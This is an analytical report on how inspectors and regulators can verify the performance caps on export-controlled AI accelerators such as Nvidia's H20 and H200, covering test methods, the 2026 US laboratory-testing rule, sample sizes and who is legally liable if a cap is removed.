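The location checks in the Chip Security Act would show where a chip is but not how fast it runs. Measuring its speed is fairly simple for anyone who has the chip and a suitable computer. Finding out whether someone could remove its cap is much harder, because a chip with a removable cap runs at the same speed as one with a permanent cap until someone removes the cap. The available checks range from reading a label to opening the package, and the more thorough ones need more time and help from the vendor.

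### Labels and the smuggling case of December 2025

An inspector can start with the model name on the card, the part number and the markings on the package, but these are easy to fake. The H20 and the H100 contain the same die, so an inspector would probably struggle to tell the bare packages apart without markings.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case in which relabelling allegedly helped hide H100 and H200 GPUs. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Over about seven months, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of these GPUs.

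Prosecutors accuse another defendant, Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of the relabelling. According to the complaint, Gong's workers removed the Nvidia labels in US warehouses and replaced them with labels bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers allegedly described the GPUs as generic computer parts. Prosecutors also allege that a third man, Benlin Yuan, helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company, which would mean that the receiving side didn't rely on the labels either.

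Nobody is accused of altering the chips, so plugging one into a computer would probably have revealed the real model within minutes. But an officer who believes a box contains generic parts has little reason to do that. A laboratory test before export wouldn't have helped, because smugglers don't apply for licences, so they never send their goods to a laboratory.

### What the vendor's software reports

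Once the card is running, the vendor's software lists its model, memory, clock limits, active links and number of SMs. The usual figure of 78 SMs for the H20 and the evidence that the A800 has eight active links both come from such listings.

The tester has to trust both the software and the card's firmware, which supplies much of the information the software reports. Testing on a clean computer with a fresh copy of the driver rules out software edited by the owner, but not altered firmware. Fraudsters have sold old gaming cards with firmware rewritten to report a newer model. Signed firmware makes this much harder on recent Nvidia cards.

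Even an accurate report can omit the most important limit. The H20's slowed tensor cores, for example, can't be detected from the number of SMs, because that count doesn't include how many operations each SM performs per cycle.

### Cryptographic attestation

Attestation adds a signature to the report. The factory gives each chip its own private key, and the vendor signs a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip, the tester sends it a random number. The chip's security hardware returns that number with hashes of the firmware it has loaded, all signed with the private key. The tester verifies the signature and compares the hashes with a list from the vendor. Since the random number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old answer.

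Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation can produce a signed report of their identity and firmware, mainly so that customers who rent a GPU can confirm that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The report would expose a false label, or firmware that has been altered or rolled back to an old version. It could also expose a changed performance setting, but only if it includes that setting.

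A valid answer doesn't prove that the chip is within its limit. The hashes describe the firmware as it was loaded, so they may stay the same if an attacker uses a flaw to change a limit while the firmware is running. The tester also relies on the vendor to confirm that the approved firmware contains the cap. If the vendor signs a faster version and adds it to the approved list, the check will still pass. An owner might also forward the random number to an unmodified chip and return that chip's answer, so the tester needs a way to confirm that the answer came from the chip in the rack.

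### Measuring arithmetic speed

The usual speed test multiplies two large matrices and times the result. For square matrices with n rows and n columns:

operations = 2 × n × n × n

Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations. At its peak 16-bit rate, an H20 would take 7.4 milliseconds and an H100 about 1.1, so even a rough test can distinguish them. Multiplying the measured speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length (here 16) gives the chip's measured total processing performance (TPP).

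The tester has to repeat the test for every number format the chip supports, because the rule uses the highest result. If Nvidia had cut only the H20's 8-bit and 16-bit tensor speeds, the chip would have exceeded its limit at 64 bits, and a laboratory that tested only the formats used in AI would have missed it.

A second difficulty is that programs rarely reach the theoretical peak, so a measurement gives only a minimum for TPP. Suppose a chip measures 2,200 and the tester believes the program reached between 85% and 95% of the peak. The true TPP is then between about 2,320 and 2,590, so it could be on either side of the limit.

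Counting operations per cycle gives a more precise answer. The tester runs a short loop of tensor instructions on one SM, counts the clock cycles and works out how many operations the SM performs per cycle. On an H20, the result should be close to 1,024 at 16 bits. Multiplying it by the number of SMs and the highest clock speed the chip can reach gives the chip's peak performance. Good cooling and matrices full of zeros help the chip reach that speed, since processing zeros uses less power.

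Some limits act only after a delay or on certain kinds of work. Running one standard benchmark for a few seconds could fail to show that a cap loosens during other tasks, or could trigger a limiter that ordinary AI programs would avoid. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test, and a vendor could make a chip behave differently when it detects a well-known benchmark. A laboratory can reduce this risk by writing its own test programs and running them for longer.

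### Measuring memory and links

To measure memory bandwidth, the tester reads and writes blocks of data far larger than the on-die cache. Like the matrix test, this test gives a figure somewhat below the theoretical rate. Filling the memory and reading it back also confirms its capacity.

Testing links takes more equipment, because a chip can't reach its full link speed unless the devices it connects to are at least as fast. An H100 connected to an H800 would seem to have the H800's slower links. The tester also has to know which connections count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the total over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, including the connection to the host computer but not traffic to other chips in the same package. For an H200, the total is about 900 GB/s over NVLink plus 128 GB/s over PCIe, so a test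 of NVLink alone would miss about an eighth of it.

BIS counts memory bandwidth separately from link bandwidth, whether the memory is inside the package or elsewhere on the board. Memory that the chip reaches over its links counts only as link bandwidth. A vendor therefore can't lower both figures by moving memory to the other end of a link.

### Looking for circuits that are switched off

The speed tests measure only what the chip can do with the vendor's restrictions in place. A tester who wants to know what else the die could do needs to know what the vendor switched off and how.

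The tester can repeat the speed tests with every driver and firmware version that the vendor has signed for the chip. If the chip runs faster with one version, the cap depends on software. Repeating the mining tests on driver 470.05 would have exposed the weakness in Nvidia's mining limiter. The vendor may still have an unreleased version that makes the chip faster, even if none of the tested versions does.

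A more thorough test is to read the fuse settings. On some chips, software can read the registers that hold copies of the fuses, including the masks that mark disabled blocks. If a mask accounts for every missing SM, the factory probably made the cut permanent. But the tester would need the vendor's documents to know what each bit does, and on recent chips the vendor may block outside access to some registers. A register can also hold a value that the firmware has since replaced. If the chip supports a signed override of the kind in Nvidia's patent, the vendor may still be able to lift the limit even when the fuse is correctly blown.

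Images of the die show all its circuits, including any that are switched off. Laboratories can photograph the circuits from the back with infrared light, which passes through thinned silicon, or remove layers and use an electron microscope. SMs are large and repetitive, so they are easy to count. An image of an H20 would show 144, so a tester who knows that 78 are active can infer that 66 are switched off. The tester can also measure the die's area with a ruler and use it to calculate performance density.

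An image doesn't show whether a visible SM works or what keeps it off. Engineers who look for faults in chips also use sensitive cameras to see which blocks give off heat or faint infrared light while the chip runs. This could confirm that an SM is idle, but one that is temporarily off might look the same as one that is permanently disabled. Close study usually ruins the chip, so engineers would use it to check each product's design once or twice, not to check every shipment.

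| Kind of cap | What shows that it works | What shows whether someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| SMs switched off | SM count and speed test | die image for the spare SMs, fuse settings for the lock |
| Tensor cores slowed | speed test in every format | fuse settings and vendor documents, if they cover the limit |
| Links switched off | link report and bandwidth test | fuse settings and a look at the board's wiring |
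| Memory channels cut or slowed | memory bandwidth test | fuse settings, the board and the memory speed limits |
| Limit set by a licence | speed test under the current licence | vendor documents and attestation of the licence |
| Different die | speed test | die image, which should show few or no spare circuits |

The slowed tensor cores in the H20 and RTX 5090 D are the hardest case. A speed test easily detects the limit, but a die image shows nothing missing, and perhaps only the vendor knows which setting enforces the limit.

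### What the January 2026 rule requires

The United States now requires a laboratory test for some chip exports to China. For chips such as the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider a licence application on its merits only if the exporter arranges for an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the country. The exporter can apply before the test if it promises to submit the laboratory's certificate before export.

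The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the sale, and it may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee.

Its task is to confirm that four figures are "at or below" those in the licence application:

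- total processing performance
- total memory bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- the capacity of the memory inside the package

Exporters must also declare the chip's peak power, but that isn't one of the four figures. The laboratory can test a representative sample of the batch instead of every chip. BIS specifies that the laboratory chooses the sample, which keeps the exporter from leaving out the bad units.

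The tester should compare a chip's measured performance with its declared figures, not with the policy's ceilings. An H200 declared at a TPP of 15,800 should fail if it turns out to have 18,000, even though that is below the ceiling of 21,000. Chips slower than declared pass, which makes sense for an export control but means that a worse test program passes more chips, including some that should fail. For example, AMD's MI325X has an advertised TPP of about 20,900. If someone shipped a chip with a true TPP of 25,000 under that description, and the laboratory's program reached only 80% of the peak, the chip would measure 20,000 and pass.

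The rule sets no test method, sample size or margin of error, so the laboratory chooses them. The exporter evidently chooses the laboratory, since it must tell BIS when it has chosen a new one. A laboratory that wants repeat business therefore has a reason not to be too strict, even if it owns no shares in the exporter. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and an exporter who uses that laboratory then loses access to the more favourable review until it finds another. BIS also promises to check exporters' certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

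The list of four figures doesn't include whether someone could raise them later. This matters little for the H200. Even if all 144 of its SMs worked and someone enabled them, its TPP would be about 17,300, still below the 21,000 threshold. It matters far more for the RTX Pro 5500 and the RTX 5090 D V2, whose caps keep them below the licensing limits. Because those cards need no licence, no laboratory has to test them, and the government in effect relies on the vendor's datasheet, even though it requires tests for the H200, which is sold at full speed.

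### A test or a tariff?

Critics argue that the laboratory requirement exists mainly to collect money. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, points out that TSMC makes these chips outside the United States. Requiring a test in the US forces Nvidia to import them first, so the government can charge its 25% tariff before they go to China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which helps explain why an import tariff was attractive. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive a court challenge, though the companies best placed to sue also benefit from it.

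Tang and Tran (2026) make the same connection between the test and the tariff in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. Nvidia (2026) does too in its report for the quarter to 26 July, where it tells investors that the tariff applies because of the US inspection and that the company hasn't been able to pass any of the cost on to customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the testing in its press release as a way to verify the chips' "performance and security". The rule lists only performance figures for the laboratory to verify, so it is unclear what the security part would involve. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the overall policy by saying that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. His statement doesn't address the point that the government may want the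 test for the tariff revenue. The test can be useful even if that is the motive, and BIS can supervise a laboratory in the United States more easily than one in Taiwan.

IAPS's more serious criticism is that BIS has almost no leverage over the buyer once the chips are in China. The H200 has no kill switch, and a threat to refuse future sales means little to a company that has already bought all the chips it needs. Tang and Tran also expect the policy to depend more on whether anyone can audit its conditions in China than on how strict those conditions look.

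### Were any chips tested in 2026?

Nvidia's filings suggest that inspections did take place. The first H200 licence came in February 2026, and Nvidia wrote in its annual report that the licence required the chips to be inspected in the United States before shipment. At first, Nvidia sold no H200s to China. An official testified to this on 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress the same in April, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). Senator Chris Coons then asked for the exact numbers of chips licensed and shipped.

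AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that shipments had begun by mid-July. Nvidia said licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or under $890 million. If Nvidia kept to its licences, all of those shipments went through an inspection.

No laboratory appears to have been publicly identified, and no test results seem to have been published. The rule requires the exporter to give the laboratory's name and address to BIS, but not to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many chips the laboratory tested, which number formats it covered or whether any chip failed. BIS may also have hurried its licence approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed them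 up, but their account isn't evidence that anyone rushed the tests.

### How many chips to test

Sampling is good at finding stray units, such as a few faster chips hidden in a large batch. If the laboratory picks at random from a large batch and its test recognises every bad unit, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of bad units)^(number tested)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, the laboratory needs to test 59 chips if 5% of the batch is bad, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. It needs to test 299 if 1% is bad, and 2,995 if 0.1% is bad. Dividing three by the share of bad chips gives the approximate number to test.

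The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the batch. James reports that the US licences allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 H200s each. A sample of 299 is only 0.3% of that, but it would probably include at least one bad chip if 1,000 of the 100,000 were bad. If only 100 were bad, the chance would be about 26%. If the test detects only 80% of bad chips, finding a 1% share with the same confidence takes a sample of 373 instead of 299.

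Large samples protect mainly against someone substituting other chips. A careful test of a single chip could reveal a design mistake, such as Nvidia setting the tensor rate too high, because chips of the same model normally have the same cap. To guard against swaps after the test, the laboratory should also record the identity of every chip in the batch and seal the boxes, although the rule requires neither step.

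No sample size helps against a cap that someone removes after delivery. On the day of the test, the share of bad units is zero, and the formula gives:

1 − (1 − 0)^299 = 0

The 299 tested chips passed, and the rest of the batch of 100,000 would pass too. But if a buyer later found a firmware flaw that unlocked this chip model, every chip in the batch could exceed the limit.

### Checking chips after delivery

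The most direct check would be to send inspectors to the data centre with their own test computers. But BIS can visit a buyer in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, and it must first find the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that an investigation found licensed buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. Tang and Tran warn that companies can also move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company.

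Inspectors would need to control the machine during the test, because an owner who has unlocked a chip can temporarily slow it down by restoring the original firmware or lowering the clock. Sending a calculation over the internet and timing the reply is therefore nearly useless. A fast reply would prove that the chip is unlocked, but the owner can always reply slowly.

The vendor or a regulator could repeat attestation remotely, sending each chip a new random number every month and checking the signed reply for changes to its firmware. For a cap set in firmware, this would be the most useful remote check, provided that the signed report covered the limit itself. It couldn't detect a change that left the reported hashes intact. It also requires the owner to answer, so the sale contract or the licence would have to set some consequence for not replying. Current H200 licences are a weak basis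 for that because BIS has little leverage once the chips have arrived.

Nvidia also has software that reports which country a chip is in. Tang and Tran say that prototype location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles, and that Nvidia's version seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which would exclude the H20 and H200. Experts in their working group saw the software as a way to narrow the search. A regulator with a few inspectors could start with the chips that had stopped responding or had turned up in the wrong country. However, a chip's location doesn't show how fast it runs, and an owner could unlock a chip without moving it.

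Vendor reports could cover more, because drivers can record clock speeds, power use and how busy the tensor cores are. A long record of speeds that should be impossible under a cap would be strong evidence that the cap was gone. But the buyer would have to let the software send this data to a US company, which few Chinese companies or officials would accept after the dispute over backdoors in the H20. Tang and Tran's working group was also more cautious about monitoring what chips do than about checking where they are, because of the risks to users' privacy.

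A regulator can gather some evidence without permission. It can buy used cards in China and test them, and watch for workshops that advertise an unlocking service. It can also read the detailed speed measurements that Chinese engineers publish, as Ant Group and Tencent have done for the H20. A published measurement of 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an H20 would show that the chip's cap had failed. But a buyer who wanted to keep an unlocked chip secret would not publish, so these checks are likely to catch an unlocking technique that has spread widely and miss one that a single laboratory keeps to itself.

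## Who is responsible if a cap is removed

If someone unlocked a capped chip, responsibility would depend on whether US export rules apply to the chip's performance as sold or to the performance its hardware could reach. BIS has treated link speed, arithmetic speed and transistors differently on this question. Its clearest statement on locked performance dates from 2006 and concerns an older rule for computers.

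### "Programmable to have"

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on fast chips that "have or are programmable to have" links carrying 600 GB/s. A chip with slower links was still controlled if someone could program them to reach that speed. The rule had no similar wording for arithmetic speed.

Nvidia answered that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* attributes this to the A800's hardware, but "hardware" is the outlet's word, not part of the quotation. The statement Nvidia gave Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, doesn't mention hardware, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia used fuses.

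The wording required less than Nvidia's design may suggest. The A800 would have stayed under 600 GB/s with ten links and exceeded it with eleven. Nvidia therefore had to make at least two of the twelve links impossible for any program to enable, and prevent programs from speeding up the rest. It could have left the other two disabled links under software control.

BIS didn't specify who had to be able to do the programming. On a strict reading, a chip would fail even if only Nvidia could restore the links, by issuing new signed firmware. On a narrower reading, it would fail only if a customer could restore them. A cap set by fuses passes on both readings, while a cap in signed firmware passes only on the narrower one, so the ambiguity gave vendors a reason to set caps in hardware.

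That reason disappeared in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link-speed test from entry 3A090, including the words "programmable to have", although it told a commenter in the same rule that it was keeping the parameter. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the entry without those words. The reprinted entry uses "programmable" only in the name of a type of chip whose logic customers can configure.

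BIS still uses similar language for computers. A neighbouring entry covers electronic assemblies designed or modified "to be capable of enhancing performance by aggregation". A vendor's lawyer could argue that BIS would have used such words in 3A090 if it had wanted to count what a chip could be modified to do.

### What counts towards TPP

The technical notes to 3A090 contain no rule for disabled or locked units, and their instructions point in different directions. The exporter must add up the performance of every processing unit "on the integrated circuit", at the maximum that is theoretically possible. But BIS also assumes that the maximum is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The H20 shows how much the choice matters:

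| What counts | The H20's TPP |
|---|---|
| all 144 SMs on the die, at full speed | about 17,300 |
| the 78 active SMs, without the limit on their tensor cores | about 9,400 |
| the published performance | 2,368 |

The instruction to include every unit on the chip, read literally, supports the first figure. The 2022 version more explicitly described the maximum as the rate "when all processing elements are operating simultaneously". BIS dropped those words in 2023 but kept the instruction to add up all the units, so the change may have had no legal effect. A vendor could argue that a permanently disabled SM has a theoretical maximum of zero.

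The government's behaviour supports the published figure. If BIS counted disabled SMs, the H20 would have needed a licence from the day it went on sale, and the letter of April 2025 would have been unnecessary. The middle figure is harder to rule out, because BIS may never have had to decide whether performance that the vendor can restore with a signed file is "theoretically possible".

It is also unclear whether BIS can set aside the assumption about brochures when a chip turns out to run faster than its maker claims, because the notes don't cover this. A vendor that knowingly published a low figure could hardly rely on the assumption. The H20 seems to have no public datasheet to rely on.

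### How an older rule treated locked performance

The United States rates whole computers by Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) instead. APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. Like TPP, it uses the theoretical maximum and relies on the manufacturer's claims. A committee of industry and government experts developed APP, and BIS consulted the same committee on TPP.

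The committee also prepared a question-and-answer manual, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). One question concerns a computer whose owner can pay the manufacturer to make it faster. If only the manufacturer or its authorised agent can raise the performance, the exporter rates the computer "on an as-shipped basis". If someone boosts it later, the exporter has to recalculate the rating. Another answer excludes from the rating any processors that are hidden from the programmer and so can't contribute results. But if a computer has several modes, the rating is based on the fastest one.

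Under these answers, an accelerator's rating would depend on who can undo its cap. SMs disabled by fuses would not count, because no program can use them. A chip with a firmware cap that only Nvidia can lift would be rated as shipped. If customers could switch the cap off, the chip would be rated at its full speed, because that would be its fastest mode. A leaked key or a public firmware flaw could change the rating of chips not yet shipped, because others could then unlock them too.

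AMD follows this approach for its server processors. In April 2026 AMD (2026) published a separate APP for each model. The list gives no core counts, but the published specifications of two models, the EPYC 9654 and 9634, reproduce its figures:

EPYC 9654: 96 cores × 16 operations per cycle × 3.7 gigahertz × 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 1.705

EPYC 9634: 84 cores × 16 × 3.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 1.492

Both processors contain 12 small dies with eight cores each, so the 9634 also has 96 cores, 12 of them disabled. AMD doesn't count the disabled ones. Nobody has had much reason to object, since the licensing threshold for computers is 70 and the fastest processor on the list reaches only 5.4.

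None of this binds the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it applies TPP. In 2023 BIS considered a similar practitioner's guide for 3A090 but decided to simplify the entry instead. Its first answers to questions about the 2022 rule covered other matters, such as Hong Kong, encryption and the activities of US citizens, according to the National Law Review. Later answers include technical guidance on calculating performance, according to JD Supra, but locked units still don't appear in the technical notes as reprinted in 2025. A vendor that depends on a firmware cap would be wise to ask BIS for a written opinion.

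### Counting transistors instead

Under one BIS rule, a factory or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip, regardless of its fuses or firmware. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance required from 31 January, according to the Federal Register (2025).

The company can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the threshold rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Packaging must take place outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or at a company on BIS's approved list.

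The Bureau of Industry and Security allows two ways to estimate the count. The simpler one is:

transistors = die area × the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimetre

An estimate that assumes a chip uses all the available transistor density can greatly overstate the number of transistors, because few designs do. In a borderline case, the company can use design software to count the transistors in the die's layout file. That count must include "both active and passive" transistors.

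The H20's die has 80 billion transistors, nearly three times the threshold of 30 billion. Switching off SMs doesn't change that count, and nobody could change it after the sale. At the same density, a die of about 305 square millimetres would reach the threshold.

But a designer that BIS has approved or authorised can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density, so the decision again depends on claimed performance. The presumption applies only to factories and packaging companies, not to resellers or buyers.

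A strict transistor limit would have been much harsher and would have covered the RTX 5080, which has about 46 billion transistors but a TPP of only 3,600. Performance density is something of a compromise because it divides claimed performance by physical area.

### Is unlocking a kind of production?

US rules control chips and the software and know-how for developing or producing them. The regulations define production broadly, to include integration, assembly and testing. If unlocking a chip counts as production, sending someone in China the instructions or the file to unlock it could require a licence, even if no chip crosses a border.

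The closest official statement is about computers. In 2023, a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which technology it controls when a computer contains a controlled chip. BIS replied that a computer may reach the limit through "a relatively unsophisticated step, such as inserting a card in a slot", and that it would consider that step development or production. It added that other cases may need more know-how, which may then count as controlled technology.

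Applying BIS's answer to a performance cap is an inference, because BIS was not discussing unlocking. The comparison is fairly close, though, because installing new firmware, like inserting a card, is a simple step that can take hardware over a limit. A buyer could argue that changing a setting is ordinary use, and in the same rule BIS excluded know-how for using such computers from control. But inserting a card also looks like ordinary use, and BIS didn't treat it that way.

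On this reading, complex unlocking methods are easier to control than simple ones. Detailed instructions for defeating a chip's security would probably count as production technology, while an instruction like "install this file" might be too trivial to count. The file could still fall under a separate entry for software specially designed to produce controlled chips.

A tool that anyone could download freely might fall outside both controls, because the regulations exclude published information and software. NiceHash offered its mining unlock to the public in roughly this way.

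### If the vendor's cap is weak

Suppose Nvidia sells a card in China with a firmware cap, and a buyer later bypasses the cap. If BIS judges the card by its performance as sold, the card complied on the day of export, and a later change doesn't make that export illegal. Entry 3A090 doesn't specify how hard a cap must be to bypass.

Nvidia would be in a weaker position if it learned of the flaw and kept shipping. The regulations bar a company from selling an item with knowledge that a violation is about to occur, and "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. But this rule helps BIS only if the buyer violates the regulations by unlocking the chip, which is doubtful. BIS might have a stronger argument that a chip that can be unlocked by a publicly known method already has the higher TPP when it leaves the factory.

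The vendor would be more exposed to liability if it supplied the unlock itself. An accidental release like Nvidia's driver 470.05 could be an unlicensed export of production software, if unlocking counts as production. BIS can impose civil penalties without showing that a company meant to break the law, so a vendor that made an honest mistake might still face a penalty, though a smaller one.

### If a reseller unlocks chips before re-export

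Responsibility is clearest when a reseller in a third country removes the cap before shipping the chips to China. US rules cover re-exports from one foreign country to another, and they apply to many chips made in Taiwan because the factories there use US technology. If a reseller could remove the tensor limit from H20s, the chips would have a TPP of about 9,400 when they left, so shipping them to China would require a full licence even if BIS counts only enabled performance.

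Describing H20s with the cap removed as ordinary H20s on the export papers would also be a false statement. A wilful violation of the export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction.

Others could also become liable, because nobody may resell or service a chip they know was exported without a required licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security interprets servicing broadly, including inspection, testing, calibration and repair. A maintenance company that recognised the unlocked chips would therefore have to refuse the work.

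### If a buyer in China unlocks its own chips

A Chinese company that unlocks chips in its own data centre doesn't export anything. The licence requirement also covers transfers within China, but the regulations define these as a change of user or end use, and neither changes if the same company keeps using the chips for the same purpose. The unlocking alone may therefore break no US rule, unless the company accepted a condition against it in a licence or contract.

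Selling the chips to another Chinese company would be a transfer, and whether the seller needed a licence would depend on the type of chip. An unlocked H20 is a data-centre chip with a TPP of 9,400, above the 4,800 threshold, so the seller would need a full licence. An unlocked RTX 5090 D would have a TPP of about 6,700, the same as an ordinary RTX 5090. As a gaming card, it could qualify for the exception that requires advance notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS confirms in its answers on the 2023 rule that transfers within a country don't need this notice, so the seller could pass the card on without notifying it if the exception's other conditions were met.

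Moving the work to a data centre abroad wouldn't necessarily help the buyer. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on enforcing licence requirements for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (BIS, 2026) confirms that the guidance covers computers containing controlled chips as well as the chips themselves.

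Even where the law supports BIS, it can't search a Chinese data centre or arrest its managers. Its main sanction is to blacklist the company and cut off future supplies. Tang and Tran say US policy in January 2026 sent mixed signals about how far Washington will go to influence what happens to chips after shipment.

Nobody is publicly known to have removed the cap from one of Nvidia's export accelerators, and a removal could be penalized only if it were discovered. The smuggling case against Alan Hao Hsu concerned H100s and H200s, which had no cap.

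### Moving the line

When BIS has been unhappy with a capped chip, it has changed the limits. Fortune (2023) describes the A800 and H800 as Nvidia's response to a ban that had put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version* reports that the October 2023 rule then effectively banned both chips from China. Nvidia later sold a workstation version of the A800 in North America.

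The letter that stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 followed the same pattern. Nvidia told investors the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter set new limits on bandwidth, which Nvidia had never capped on the H20.

Requiring a licence for a chip is much easier for BIS than proving a violation. It doesn't have to show that anyone unlocked a chip, decide whether disabled SMs count or identify the person responsible. It can also act quickly. In 2023 it defended short deadlines by arguing that a six-month delay to the first rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. If a researcher published a working unlock for the RTX Pro 5500, BIS would probably respond first by requiring a licence for the card.

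Vendors can also lose more from a new export restriction than from most fines. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling to the Chinese company Huawei without licences, then a record for BIS. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge because of the H20 letter, 15 times that amount, although it had complied with the published limits. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to make their caps hard to remove, even if no rule requires it.

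A new export limit does not affect chips that buyers already have. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024, after BIS had stopped further sales of the chip to China. If a Chinese company unlocked accelerators it already owned, a ban on further shipments would not slow them back down.
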